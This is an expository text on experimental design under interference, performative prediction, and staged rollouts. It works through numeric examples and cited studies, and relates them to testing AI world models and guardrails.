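### When every trial gives the wrong answer

Everything so far assumes that an action affects only the unit that receives it. Interference occurs when treating one unit changes the outcome of another. It is common where units share something scarce, such as road space, jobs or power line capacity.

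Suppose many units on a network can each take an action that helps itself but adds to congestion for everyone. If a share s of the units act, the failure rate is (4 + 10s)% for those that act and (6 + 10s)% for the rest.

| Share acting | Failures among those acting | Failures among the rest | Difference | Failures overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 6% | – | 6% |
| 25% | 6.5% | 8.5% | −2 points | 8% |
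| 50% | 9% | 11% | −2 points | 10% |
| 75% | 11.5% | 13.5% | −2 points | 12% |
| 100% | 14% | – | – | 14% |

In every trial, the estimated effect of acting is a 2-point drop in the failure rate, whatever share of the units is treated. But if all units act instead of none, the failure rate rises by 8 points, from 6% to 14%. A larger trial of the same kind would estimate the 2-point drop more precisely but still wouldn't measure the effect of full deployment.

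In a network of 10,000 units, each additional unit that acts prevents an average of 0.02 failures of its own but causes about 0.1 across the network. A guardrail that checks only the effect on the acting unit will approve every request, and each approval will make the network less safe.

A world model that ignores congestion predicts failure rates of 4% for units that act and 6% for the rest. The 2-point difference is exactly right in every trial, but the rates themselves are too low. With half the units acting, both groups would fail 5 points more often than predicted. Testers should treat such an excess as a warning, although a hot summer could also cause it. In a cautious first trial with 1% of units acting, the excess would be only 0.1 points and very hard to notice.

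Interference also greatly increases the number of potential outcomes. Each unit has only two without interference, but if its outcome can depend on everyone's treatment, each unit in a group of 20 has more than a million. No trial can estimate them all, so every design for dealing with interference assumes some limit on how effects spread.

### Customers competing for the same rooms

Online marketplaces run many experiments and have had to deal with interference. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (Johari and Murthy, 2026) examines whether a booking site should randomise its customers or its listings.

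Suppose 1,000 customers compete for 10 rooms, all of which will be booked in any case, and a new page design doubles the chance that a customer tries to book. If the site shows the design to a random half of its customers, that half will get about two thirds of the rooms, and the design will appear to double bookings, even though showing it to everyone would add no bookings. If the site instead applies the design to a random half of the rooms, the rooms in both groups will fill up and the trial will correctly find no effect.

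Johari and Murthy prove a more general result for markets in which one side is much scarcer than the other. Under fairly mild conditions, randomising the scarcer side removes the main part of the bias, while randomising the larger side can leave it in place. Randomising the larger side provides more units but doesn't improve the order of the variance, because the scarcer side limits the number of bookings. Their model assumes that customers arrive one at a time and book at most one listing each, and its only outcome is completed bookings. Many systems, including the congested network, have no scarce side to randomise.

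Another approach is to keep the ordinary trial and model the interference. *Global Average Treatment Effects for Individualized Randomization Experiments with Aggregate Data* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a ride-hailing company that gives a random group of passengers a subsidy. The subsidised passengers request more rides, which leaves fewer drivers for the others. The unadjusted difference between the groups equals the full-deployment effect only if supply and demand would be the same whether everyone or no one received the subsidy, which is unlikely.

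The method uses hourly averages for each group to estimate how the subsidy changes supply and demand, and how these change the value of completed rides. It then calculates the result if no passengers had the subsidy and if all of them did. This assumes that other passengers' subsidies matter only through the share of passengers who have one. The calculation also extrapolates, since a trial with two groups always has some passengers with the subsidy and some without. If congestion on a network began only when 80% of units acted, a formula fitted to data from around 50% would miss it.

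### Randomising whole groups

If interference stays within groups, experimenters can assign all the units in a group to the same treatment. Suppose the congested network consists of districts that share no lines, and the failure rate is 14% in districts where every unit acts and 6% in districts where none does. The full-deployment effect is the difference, 8 percentage points.

Assigning whole districts makes the estimate less precise, because units in the same district tend to have similar outcomes. Assigning groups of m units multiplies the number of units needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 5.95. A trial that needed 393 units per arm would then need about 2,340 per arm, which rounds up to 24 groups.

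Groups are also rarely isolated from each other. Suppose 30% of the units that congest a given unit are in districts with the opposite treatment. The failure rate is then 4% + 7% = 11% in acting districts and 6% + 3% = 9% in the others, so the trial measures an increase of 2 percentage points instead of 8. If the share is 10% instead of 30%, the rates are 13% and 7%, and the measured increase is 6 points.

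Leakage of 30% between the arms of a trial is realistic. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) describes how LinkedIn tests the effect of a new feed on the people who post. The company groups each poster with the viewers who interact with them most and gives the whole group the same version of the feed. With an earlier method, about 30% of posters' interactions were with viewers in the opposite arm. Excluding every poster with leakage above 20% removed about 85% of posters but lowered overall leakage only from 30.0% to 28.7%, because the viewers of excluded posters still interacted with the posters who remained.

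A newer method removes the worst posters a few at a time and reassigns their viewers to the remaining posters. It brought leakage below 10% and doubled the test's power. Grouping posters who share many viewers reduced leakage by roughly another 56%. The remaining posters are not typical of all posters, so Su and Yan have to reweight the results to estimate the effect on the whole site.

Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, group users of the video platform Kuaishou by how much they follow, message and share with each other. Ordinary clustering can produce groups so large that the random assignment of one could determine the whole result. They recommend capping each group at 0.1% to 1% of users. They also use people's behaviour before the experiment to predict part of the variation in outcomes, which recovers some of the lost precision.

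### Switching the whole system on and off

When a system can't be divided into separate groups, experimenters can treat all of it for some periods and none of it for others. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that compares fares of $2 and $2.20 a mile across a city. The company divides 20,000 ride requests into 20 blocks of 1,000 and tosses a coin to set the fare for each block. Everyone in the city faces the same fare at any given time, so riders with different fares never compete. But the experiment has only 20 independent assignments for its 20,000 requests.

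The design assumes that nobody reacts to a future fare, as riders would if they put off a trip because a lower price had been announced. It also assumes that the effects of past fares disappear within a known time. If an earlier fare can affect where drivers are for the next 200 requests, analysts have to ignore the first 200 requests of each block.

Getting this time wrong can bring back the original error. Suppose congestion on the power network takes a full block to build up or clear, so it always depends on the previous block's setting. Whatever the current setting, the previous one was on half the time, so congestion adds an average of 5 points to the failure rate. The average failure rate is then 4% + 5 = 9% in blocks where units act and 6% + 5 = 11% in the others. The measured benefit is again 2 points, even though the experiment switched the whole network each time.

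Liu and Zhong provide tests that can show when effects last longer than assumed. They test the shortest duration first, then longer ones until a test fails to reject the assumed duration. The rejected durations give a lower bound on how long the effects last, but failing to reject a duration doesn't prove that the effects have ended by then.

Allowing for long-lasting effects reduces the amount of usable data. If the fare's effects last for 1,500 requests, Liu and Zhong's method has to join blocks in pairs and keep only the pairs in which both blocks happened to have the same fare. On average, that leaves 5 of the 10 pairs. There are only 32 ways to assign two fares to five pairs, so even the most extreme result would have a two-sided p-value of about 6%. Longer blocks would help, but the experiment would then take longer or have fewer blocks.

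### Connections that change during the trial

Fixed groups can also become outdated during an experiment, because drivers move around a city and people make new contacts. *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (Jia, Frazier and colleagues, 2025) divides both space and time into blocks. At the start of each period, drivers are grouped anew by the region they are in, and a coin toss assigns each region a treatment. Drivers keep that treatment until the period ends, even if they leave the region.

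Jia and colleagues' estimator uses a driver's outcome only if the driver and everyone who could have affected them had the same treatment over a recent period. It then weights the outcome by the inverse of the probability of meeting that condition. If a driver's recent contacts fall into five independently assigned blocks, each with a 50% chance of treatment, the probability that all five are treated is 1 in 32, so the outcome gets a weight of 32. As in off-policy evaluation, large weights make the estimate less precise. Jia and colleagues prove that the mean squared error still falls in inverse proportion to the number of blocks, multiplied by a factor that grows with how interconnected the units are.

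The proof assumes that the influence of the past fades exponentially and that the treatment doesn't affect who interacts with whom. The second assumption would fail if a higher fare drew drivers into a different part of the city. It would also often fail on a power network, because rerouting changes which lines depend on each other.

### Treating different shares in different places

A saturation design directly measures how outcomes change with the share of units treated, which none of the designs above does. It randomises the share treated in each area, then randomly selects which units there receive the treatment. On the congested network, it would reproduce the table above. Testers could use a world model to predict every number in the table before the trial, and a model that left out congestion would clearly fail.

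Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to study a French programme that paid private agencies to help graduates under 30 find work. Most of the graduates had been out of work for at least six months. An agency received the full fee only if a client found a job lasting more than six months and was still employed six months later. The worry was that clients would simply take jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people.

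The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly set the share of eligible job seekers offered the programme in each area at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only about 35% of those offered it enrolled, so the results describe the effect of the offer. The main analysis covers 11,806 people who were not already working at the time of assignment.

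| Comparison after eight months | Fixed-term job of at least six months | Any long-term job |
|---|---|---|
| Offered the programme, compared with others in the same areas | +2.3 points | +2.5 points |
| Not offered it, compared with people in untouched areas | −1.3 points | −2.1 points |
| Offered the programme, compared with people in untouched areas | +1.0 points | +0.4 points |

An ordinary trial would have produced only the first row, and the programme would have looked like a success. The last row suggests that much of the apparent gain reflected losses to people who were not offered help, although neither of its figures is statistically significant. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that by twelve months the people offered help had lost even their advantage over others in the same areas.

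The evidence for displacement is weaker than it may look in the table. The loss of 1.3 points could easily be chance, and the loss of 2.1 is significant only at the 10% level. Displacement was clearer among men than among women, a difference that Crépon and colleagues did not expect and could not fully explain. But displacement was also stronger in weak job markets, as their economic model predicted, because there are fewer vacancies.

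Even with 235 areas, the study could not show that displacement increased with the share of people treated. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so raising the share of them offered the programme from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young job seekers offered it by just 9.5 points. The study also had no data on displacement among ineligible people, so the true net effect may be worse than the last row indicates. The comparison assumes that the programme did not affect untreated areas. This is plausible because only 17% of eligible young people who found a job in a given quarter had to move for it, but it is not certain.

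### Cash that also helped the neighbours

Interference can hide benefits as well as harms. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Egger, Haushofer and colleagues studied payments of about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. They divided 653 villages into areas and randomly chose whether one third or two thirds of the villages in each area would receive payments. In treated villages, every household with a thatched roof qualified, or about a third of all households.

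About a year and a half after the payments began, recipients and households that received nothing were both spending roughly 13% more than they would have without the programme. Local businesses had earned more and paid more in wages, while prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar transferred raised local economic activity by about $2.50. Because spending rose in both groups, a trial that compared recipients with their neighbours could have missed most of these effects.

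Randomising by village was not enough to contain the effects, because the average household lived within 2 km of seven other villages. In a simple comparison of treated and control villages, recipients spent $294 more a year, adjusted for local prices. When the analysis also accounted for money paid to nearby villages, the figure was $339. The researchers did not know beforehand how far effects would spread, so they used a rule fixed in advance to choose between models covering distances of up to 20 km. For almost every outcome, they ended up with the shortest distance, 2 km.

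The study could not detect any effect that reached all the villages equally, because there would be no unaffected villages for comparison. One of the researchers co-founded GiveDirectly, the charity that made the payments, though the team filed several analysis plans in advance.

Spillovers made the French programme look better than it was and would have made the Kenyan payments look worse. The direction of the error depends on whether units compete for something fixed, such as jobs in a recession, or create demand for what others sell, so a developer can't assume that ignoring interference gives a cautious estimate.

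### The same contract under two employers

A trial can measure an effect correctly and still mislead if the action changes when someone else carries it out. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues tested this with 192 Kenyan primary schools (*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, 2018). They randomly assigned 64 schools to get an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract from the charity World Vision, 64 to get one on the same terms from the government, and 64 to get none. Earlier trials, mostly of small programmes, had found that such teachers improved pupils' learning.

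In the main analysis, the charity's teachers raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations, while the government's raised them by 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. This contrast depends on adjusting for earlier test scores, because the government's schools happened to start ahead. Without the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, and the difference could easily be chance. Bold and colleagues found no sign of a fault in the randomisation and give good reasons for adjusting, but the gap is less certain than it appears from the main figures.

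Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. Government schools received fewer monitoring visits, and their teachers waited longer for their pay. The size of the national programme probably mattered too. Four months after the trial began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the teachers' union campaigned for them to get permanent jobs. Surveys suggest this made teachers in the government's part of the trial less likely to believe their jobs depended on their performance. A charity's small trial would not have provoked such a campaign.

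To predict the effects of hiring a teacher on a fixed-term contract, a world model therefore needs information about who does the hiring and how many other teachers they hire at the same time. Similarly, if specialists supervise an AI system's actions during a trial but overworked staff take over afterwards, the model needs information about who is supervising. Testers should run at least part of the trial with the staff and procedures that will be used in practice.

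### Systems with one copy and actions nobody should try

Cluster and saturation designs need several nearly independent copies of the system. A country has one currency and often a single interconnected power grid, so a trial of a change to either would have no comparison group. The Kenyan payments were large locally but came to less than 0.1% of the national economy. The trial could not show how the central bank or the exchange rate would respond to a national programme, or what would happen if taxes funded it.

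Experimenters can switch an action on and off in a single system if the system quickly returns to its earlier state. This doesn't work for changes that are permanent or take years to develop, including people's gradual adaptation to the model. In those cases, testers can randomise smaller parts of the system, but they need a model to combine the results.

Some actions are too dangerous to randomise. To have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster that follows an action 1% of the time, researchers would have to take the action about 300 times, which would cause about three disasters on average. A rarer disaster would require a longer trial, but the expected number of disasters would still be about three, even if the action caused one only once in a million times.

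Testers can instead randomise milder versions of the action, such as rerouting a small amount of power for a few minutes with engineers ready to reverse it. This can reveal errors in the model's predictions about small changes. Like a log of similar policies, though, it gives no direct evidence about large ones.

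## When the world responds to the model's use

A trial measures what an action does while most of the surrounding system stays as it was. Once a world model is in wide use, people may also react to the model. Drivers avoid a road that a navigation app predicts will be congested, so the congestion never appears. A bank charges a borrower more because its model predicts a default, and the higher payments make default more likely. This effect is called performativity, and it can make a model wrong once people use it, even if the model was accurate in every earlier test.

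The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority changes the economy it describes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. A forecast that allows for its own effect can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. If both lie between 0 and 1, a graph of the outcome against the forecast must meet the line where they are equal, and a forecast at that point comes true.

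In 1976 Robert Lucas raised a related objection to the models that governments used to choose economic policies. The Lucas critique is that relationships estimated from past data reflect how people behaved under past policies, so they may no longer hold when the policy changes. For example, the data might show that unemployment falls when inflation rises. If a central bank permanently raises inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms come to expect it and adjust wages and prices, and the gain in jobs may disappear. Lucas wanted economists to model what a policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences. Todd and Wolpin's model of Mexican families follows this advice, but it works only if the preferences stay the same.

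### The data that a model produces

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) states the problem in machine learning terms. Let θ be a model's parameters or a single forecast. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying θ. Deployment is therefore an intervention, and D(θ) is the distribution under do(deploy θ). The paper assumes that the same model always leads to the same distribution, so it doesn't cover cases where people slowly learn to trust a model or exploit it.

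If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, or error score, on case z, its performative risk is its average loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own use would produce.

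The stable model and the model with the lowest squared error can differ. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their formulas also work for loans. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers, of whom 70% and 30% would default if the bank made no predictions. Its model's predictions for the two groups must be equally far above and below 50%. For each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50%, that group's default rate moves 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, and exactly those shares default. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 83.3% and 16.7%, while the actual rates are 76.7% and 23.3%. Its predictions are wrong for both groups, but they push the default rates further apart, which makes each borrower's outcome easier to predict. Its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable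 model.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering. A model can lower its loss by learning more about the world or by steering the world towards something easier to predict. A guardrail needs correct probabilities, which in this example only the stable model provides. Developers who keep whichever model has the lowest error after deployment could choose one that makes outcomes more predictable but worse.

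Stability is also easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers can confirm stability from the data that one deployed model produces, but to confirm optimality they would have to know how every alternative model performs on the data it would produce. However, testers will never find a reason in a stable model's data to change it, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that its performative risk can be far from the lowest possible.

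Neither property shows whether deploying the model was a good idea. The bank's stable model makes exactly correct predictions, yet deploying it raises the default rate in the riskier group by 5 points. To define the effect of deployment, *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) adds a variable that Perdomo and colleagues' framework lacks, which records whether anyone deploys a model at all.

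### When retraining settles down

Developers usually deal with a changing world by retraining on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the world reacts to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most ε × d apart, where the distance between distributions is the average amount one would have to move cases to turn one into the other. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero, so retraining settles if the world reacts weakly enough to changes in the model. If any of the conditions fails,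 retraining may never settle.

The stable and optimal models are also close together when the reaction is weak. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, the two models are at most 2Lε/γ apart.

### A pilot that passes and a release that fails

Suppose a fuel supplier publishes a forecast θ of weekly demand, and people who see a high forecast buy extra in case of a shortage. If a share s of people see the forecast, mean demand is

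10 + 0.5 × s × θ

For squared error, γ/β is 1, and ε is 0.5s, so Perdomo and colleagues' condition holds however many people see the forecast.

The supplier first runs a pilot in which 10% of people see the forecast. A forecast of 10 leads to demand of 10.5, and with repeated retraining the forecast settles at 10 / 0.95, or about 10.5. The forecast is now correct on average and further retraining doesn't change it, so the pilot looks like a success.

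Then the supplier shows the same forecast to everyone. Demand jumps to about 15.3, and the forecast is 31% too low. Repeated retraining raises the forecast to 15.3, then 17.6, then 18.8, halving the error each time, until it settles at 20. The forecast is accurate again, but demand is twice what it would have been if the supplier had published nothing.

A pilot can also settle when full use would not. If the coefficient is 1.2 instead of 0.5, demand in the 10% pilot settles at about 11.4. When everyone sees the forecast, demand climbs to 23.6, 38.4 and 56.0 in successive rounds, and keeps rising until something outside the formula stops it, such as empty tanks. ε is 0.12 in the pilot but 1.2 at full use, so only the pilot meets the condition.

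### Comparing pilots of two sizes

The supplier can do better by running two pilots at once in separate regions. With the original coefficient, a pilot that reaches 10% of people settles at 10.53 and one that reaches 30% settles at 11.76. The supplier assumes that demand is b + k × s × θ, which gives two equations:

10.53 = b + k × 0.1 × 10.53

11.76 = b + k × 0.3 × 11.76

The solution is k = 0.5 and b = 10, which correctly predicts that demand will settle at 20 under full use.

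With real data the answer would be much less precise. If each pilot's mean demand has a standard error of 0.2, the 95% range for demand at full use runs from about 14.5 to 34. Larger pilots would narrow this range, partly because they require less extrapolation.

More precision doesn't help if the formula is wrong. Suppose queues form at filling stations once demand passes 14, and the sight of them adds another 8. Demand in the two pilots settles at the same values as before, so the formula still predicts 20 at full use, but demand then settles at 36. Even in a pilot that reached half of all people, demand would settle at 13.3, too low for queues to form. A straight line fits any two points, so the supplier would need at least a third pilot to test the line, and that pilot would have to be large enough to push demand past 14.

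If the outcome changes when the forecast crosses a threshold, it can also happen that no forecast comes true. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. With repeated retraining, the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The same might happen with a road that drivers avoid whenever the app predicts it will be busy. Always forecasting one half gives the lowest squared error, even though that forecast is never correct.

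### Guarantees from a pilot whose members react

Sometimes developers don't know what form the reaction will take. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on how far a model's error on a whole population can exceed its error on a sample when the sample, the population or both react to its predictions. One of their examples is a routing app that a company tests in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area.

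Their bound for a model that developers repeatedly retrain on a reacting sample, and then judge on a population that has not reacted, contains terms that shrink as the sample size n grows. It also contains a term proportional to

[(r^(T−1) − 1) / (r − 1)] × (m/n)^(1/p)

Here m is the largest number of people in the sample who change in any round, and T is the number of times developers have fitted the model. The number r combines the strength of the reaction with the model's sensitivity to its data, and p depends on how we measure the distance between distributions. When r is above 1, the term grows exponentially with the number of rounds. A larger pilot doesn't shrink the term if the same share of its members react.

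Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. When a job centre uses predictions to help more of its clients, its records increasingly reflect that help and become less reliable evidence about people elsewhere. In the worst case, the sample and the population react in opposite ways. For example, drivers in San Francisco trust the app and behave as it predicts, so it looks accurate there, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the reverse. Nothing suggests this is typical, but people who volunteer for a pilot may well trust the model more than others do.

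They illustrate the bounds with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 (3%) had changed in at least one recorded feature two weeks later. With 95% confidence, the retrained model's loss on the population was at most 0.3 higher than on the sample, and 0.29 of this came from the reaction term. A margin of 0.3 is large, since guessing 50% for everyone gives a loss of only 0.69. The records don't include past predictions, so they treat every change as a reaction, and the example does not measure a real effect.

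Rodemann and colleagues find that the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, has the tightest guarantee. Reactions in later rounds still help estimate how many people in the population will react. But this estimate uses the share who react in the pilot to predict the share who will react later. In the fuel example, some people who ignored the forecast during the pilot would react at full use because of the queues. The proofs also require the world to change smoothly with the model, so they don't cover sudden jumps.

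### Changes from inside and outside

Demand also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the forecast, such as a cold winter. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine both kinds of change by writing the distribution at time t as

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) × D(θ) + α_t × P_t

P_t is the part that the model doesn't influence, and α_t is its share. The condition for retraining to track the stable model becomes ε < γ / ((1 − α) × β), where α is the smallest share at any time. A larger outside share therefore allows a stronger reaction. However, the stable model moves whenever P_t does, and the extra loss from retraining depends on how far the stable model moves in total. Retraining on recent data therefore works well when outside conditions change slowly and badly when they change sharply and often.

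In the fuel example with a coefficient of 1.2, full use made demand grow without limit. If half of the customers never react to the forecast and have a mean demand of 10, overall mean demand settles at 25. If a cold winter then raises those customers' mean demand from 10 to 12, the direct effect on the overall mean is only 1. But after retraining, the overall mean settles at 27.5, because each higher forecast prompts the other customers to buy more.

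Changes that the model's use didn't cause can also distort a comparison of pilots. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.5, and the supplier runs the 10% pilot in autumn and the 30% pilot in winter, when basic demand has risen from 10 to 11. The same two equations now give a coefficient of 0.85 and predict that demand will settle at about 66 under full use, when it would actually settle at 22. Running the pilots at the same time in similar regions avoids this error.

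### Predictions that cause the harm they predict

A harmful prediction can cause the outcome it forecasts, so it doesn't show up as an error. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will die. If it predicts a high chance of death, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

Suppose a hospital has treated every patient intensively, and 60 of 100 patients in group A died, as did 20 of 100 in group B. A model fitted to these records predicts a 60% risk of death for group A and 20% for group B. The hospital then stops intensive treatment for anyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and 90 of the next 100 patients in group A die.

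A common measure of a medical model is the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived, counting ties as half. In this example, it rises from 0.71 to 0.85 because the hospital's decisions killed 30 more patients, which makes the model look better. The gap between the predicted death rate of 60% and the actual rate of 90% is still a warning, but retraining removes it because the new model predicts the 90% rate that occurs.

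*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can still distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk patients after deployment even though its use harms some of them. It also shows that a model whose predicted rates are correct both before and after deployment is useless for decisions. If the model predicts a 60% death rate for a group and is right both times, the death rate hasn't changed, so acting on the prediction hasn't helped the group.

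After the change, the hospital's new records include no group A patients who received intensive treatment, so the hospital can't learn from them that 30 of the 90 deaths were avoidable. To find that out, it would have to use its old records or keep giving intensive treatment to some randomly chosen patients in the group.

A useful prediction can look wrong because people acted to prevent what it predicted. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospitals that predict which patients will soon have to return after discharge. Patients with a high predicted risk get extra follow-up care, which may prevent the return. If the model predicts a 40% risk for a group of patients and only 15% come back, the model may have been wrong or the care may have worked. A guardrail that blocks dangerous actions creates the same problem, because the harm it predicted never happens. Accuracy after deployment is therefore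 a poor measure of whether a model's use is safe, and testers need to compare outcomes with and without the model.

### Measuring the effect in search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how strongly a widely used search engine shapes the behaviour it predicts. A search engine puts a result first because it predicts people will want it, but people also click on a result because it comes first. To separate these effects, the experiment used a browser extension that picked an arrangement of the results at random for each search. The study covered about 57,000 searches by more than 80 people over five months.

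On Google, moving the top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42% on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. Clicks fell by 66% when the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes to searches where Google normally shows them. The estimated effects on Bing were larger, but less precise because participants used it less.

Randomising removes the confounding in ordinary click records, but the experiment measures only the immediate reaction of individual users. The extension changed the search results of a few dozen people, so website owners had no reason to respond. If Google changed its ranking for everyone, website owners might rewrite their pages or buy more advertisements.

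### A model that includes its own influence

A natural reply is that the world model should simply predict the effects of its own use. For a single prediction, that means learning

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

which is the average outcome Y for a case with features x if someone sets the prediction to ŷ. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, examine which data would be enough. Developers at least have to record the predictions. They can then train a second model that takes the earlier predictions as an input.

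Recording the old model's predictions is not enough if it always gives the same prediction for the same features. Suppose the fuel supplier measures the cold by a number x, always forecasts demand of 2x, and is always right. Demand might depend only on the cold, or it might be x plus half the forecast, which is also 2x. The records are identical in both cases, but if a new model forecasts 3x, demand will be 2x in the first case and 2.5x in the second. When Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated data with this problem, adding the old predictions as an input made the new model generalise worse.

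They describe three ways out:

- Randomise the predictions. If the supplier adds a random amount to each forecast, the records show how demand responds to the forecast at a given level of cold. They cover only forecasts that the old system had some chance of publishing.

- Use a cutoff. If everyone with a predicted risk above 50% gets a different label, people just above and just below the line are nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes at the line reveals the label's effect. Away from the line, the method has to assume that the effects of the label and the features simply add up.

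- Rely on a difference in complexity. If the cold affects demand along a straight line but the old forecasts followed a curve, any matching curve in demand must come from the forecasts. This requires knowing that the direct effect of the cold really is a straight line.

Randomising requires the weakest assumptions but can take a very long time. Suppose other factors make weekly demand vary with a standard deviation of 2, and the supplier randomly varies its forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.5. Estimating the coefficient to within a standard error of 0.05 would take 6,400 weeks, or more than 120 years. Raising the standard deviation of the forecasts to 2 would reduce this to about eight years, but the supplier would have to make many forecasts badly wrong on purpose. For loans, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that randomising would mean assigning interest rates at random, which they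 do not expect regulators to allow. They recommend using such estimates only for small updates to the current model.

Data from before deployment can't replace knowledge of how the world will respond to the model's use. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study yes-or-no predictions that shift the probability of each outcome by a linear formula. If developers know the formula, they can correct for it using old data. But they may know only a range for each of its four coefficients. If the widths of those ranges add up to w, then for any learning method there are cases in which, with a probability of at least one half, the error rate is at least w/4 above the best possible, however much old data they have. If w is 0.2, w/4 is 5 percentage points.

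Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assume that a prediction affects only the person it concerns. But queues depend on what everyone else has seen, so randomising forecasts individually would miss their effect on queues. To measure that effect, the supplier would also have to vary the share of people who see a forecast.

Even with perfect knowledge of the response, more than one prediction might come true. Suppose half of all people see the fuel forecast, and queues still add 8 once demand passes 14. A forecast of 13.3 comes true because demand stays below 14 and no queues form, but a forecast of 24 also comes true because it causes the queues. Accuracy alone can't determine which forecast is better, so the model's developers have to specify which outcome they want.

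## Releasing in stages

Developers can learn how a system responds to full use only by getting close to full use, however well they test a world model beforehand. Most expand use in steps. In a staged release, a random 1% of users or sites might get the new system first, then 5%, 20%, 50% and finally everyone, with a test before each increase. Until the last step, each stage is a randomised trial, because those who don't yet have the new system serve as the control group. Releasing in stages also limits the damage a bad release can do before someone notices. If developers use a world model to decide which actions to allow, they can compare its predictions with outcomes at a larger scale at each stage.

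### A budget for harm

Many companies choose the size of each stage by habit. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, propose a rule that derives it from how much harm the developers are willing to risk. Let Y(1) be a unit's outcome with the new system and Y(0) its outcome without it, with higher values better. The cost of a stage is

r_t = Σ [Y(1) − Y(0)], summed over the units that get the new system in stage t

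A negative value is a loss. The developers set a budget B, which is also negative, and a small probability δ. The running total R_T of all the stages' costs must satisfy

P(R_T > B) ≥ 1 − δ

Since each unit shows only one of its two outcomes, the method estimates the missing ones from the control group.

The algorithm then divides δ among the stages. If each stage's chance of breaking the budget is at most Δ_t, given that earlier stages did not break it, the whole release stays within budget with probability at least (1 − Δ₁) × (1 − Δ₂) × … × (1 − Δ_T). With δ at 5% and ten equal stages, each Δ_t is about 0.5%. Before each stage, the algorithm uses the results so far to calculate a probability distribution for the total loss if m more units get the new system. It picks the largest m that keeps the chance of breaking the budget within Δ_t, up to half of the units available. If no m qualifies,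 no units get the new system in that stage.

Suppose the power network's operators will accept 50 extra failures from rerouting, with a 5% tolerance at each stage. In the first stage they reroute 200 cases and leave 200 alone, and see 30 and 22 failures. The estimated effect is 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.4, so without other information there is a 5% chance that the true effect exceeds 9.5 points. At 9.5 points, 525 reroutings would use up the budget, so the next stage can include at most 325. If the 525 cases then show the true effect of 7 points, the cautious estimate rises to 10.6 points, which allows only about 470 cases in total. The release stops after about 37 extra failures. (This leaves out chance variation in individual cases, which Li and colleagues' version includes and which makes the stages smaller.)

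In simulations with four kinds of outcome, losses exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, against an allowed 5%. In a fifth simulation, the effect of the new system got worse at every stage, and the method failed to control the risk. The method forecasts each stage from the previous ones, so it does not protect against harm that grows as the release expands.

### Looking at the data more than once

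An earlier framework from Uber focuses on detecting faults quickly. It checks the results continuously and alerts developers as soon as an important measure gets significantly worse (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019, *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*).

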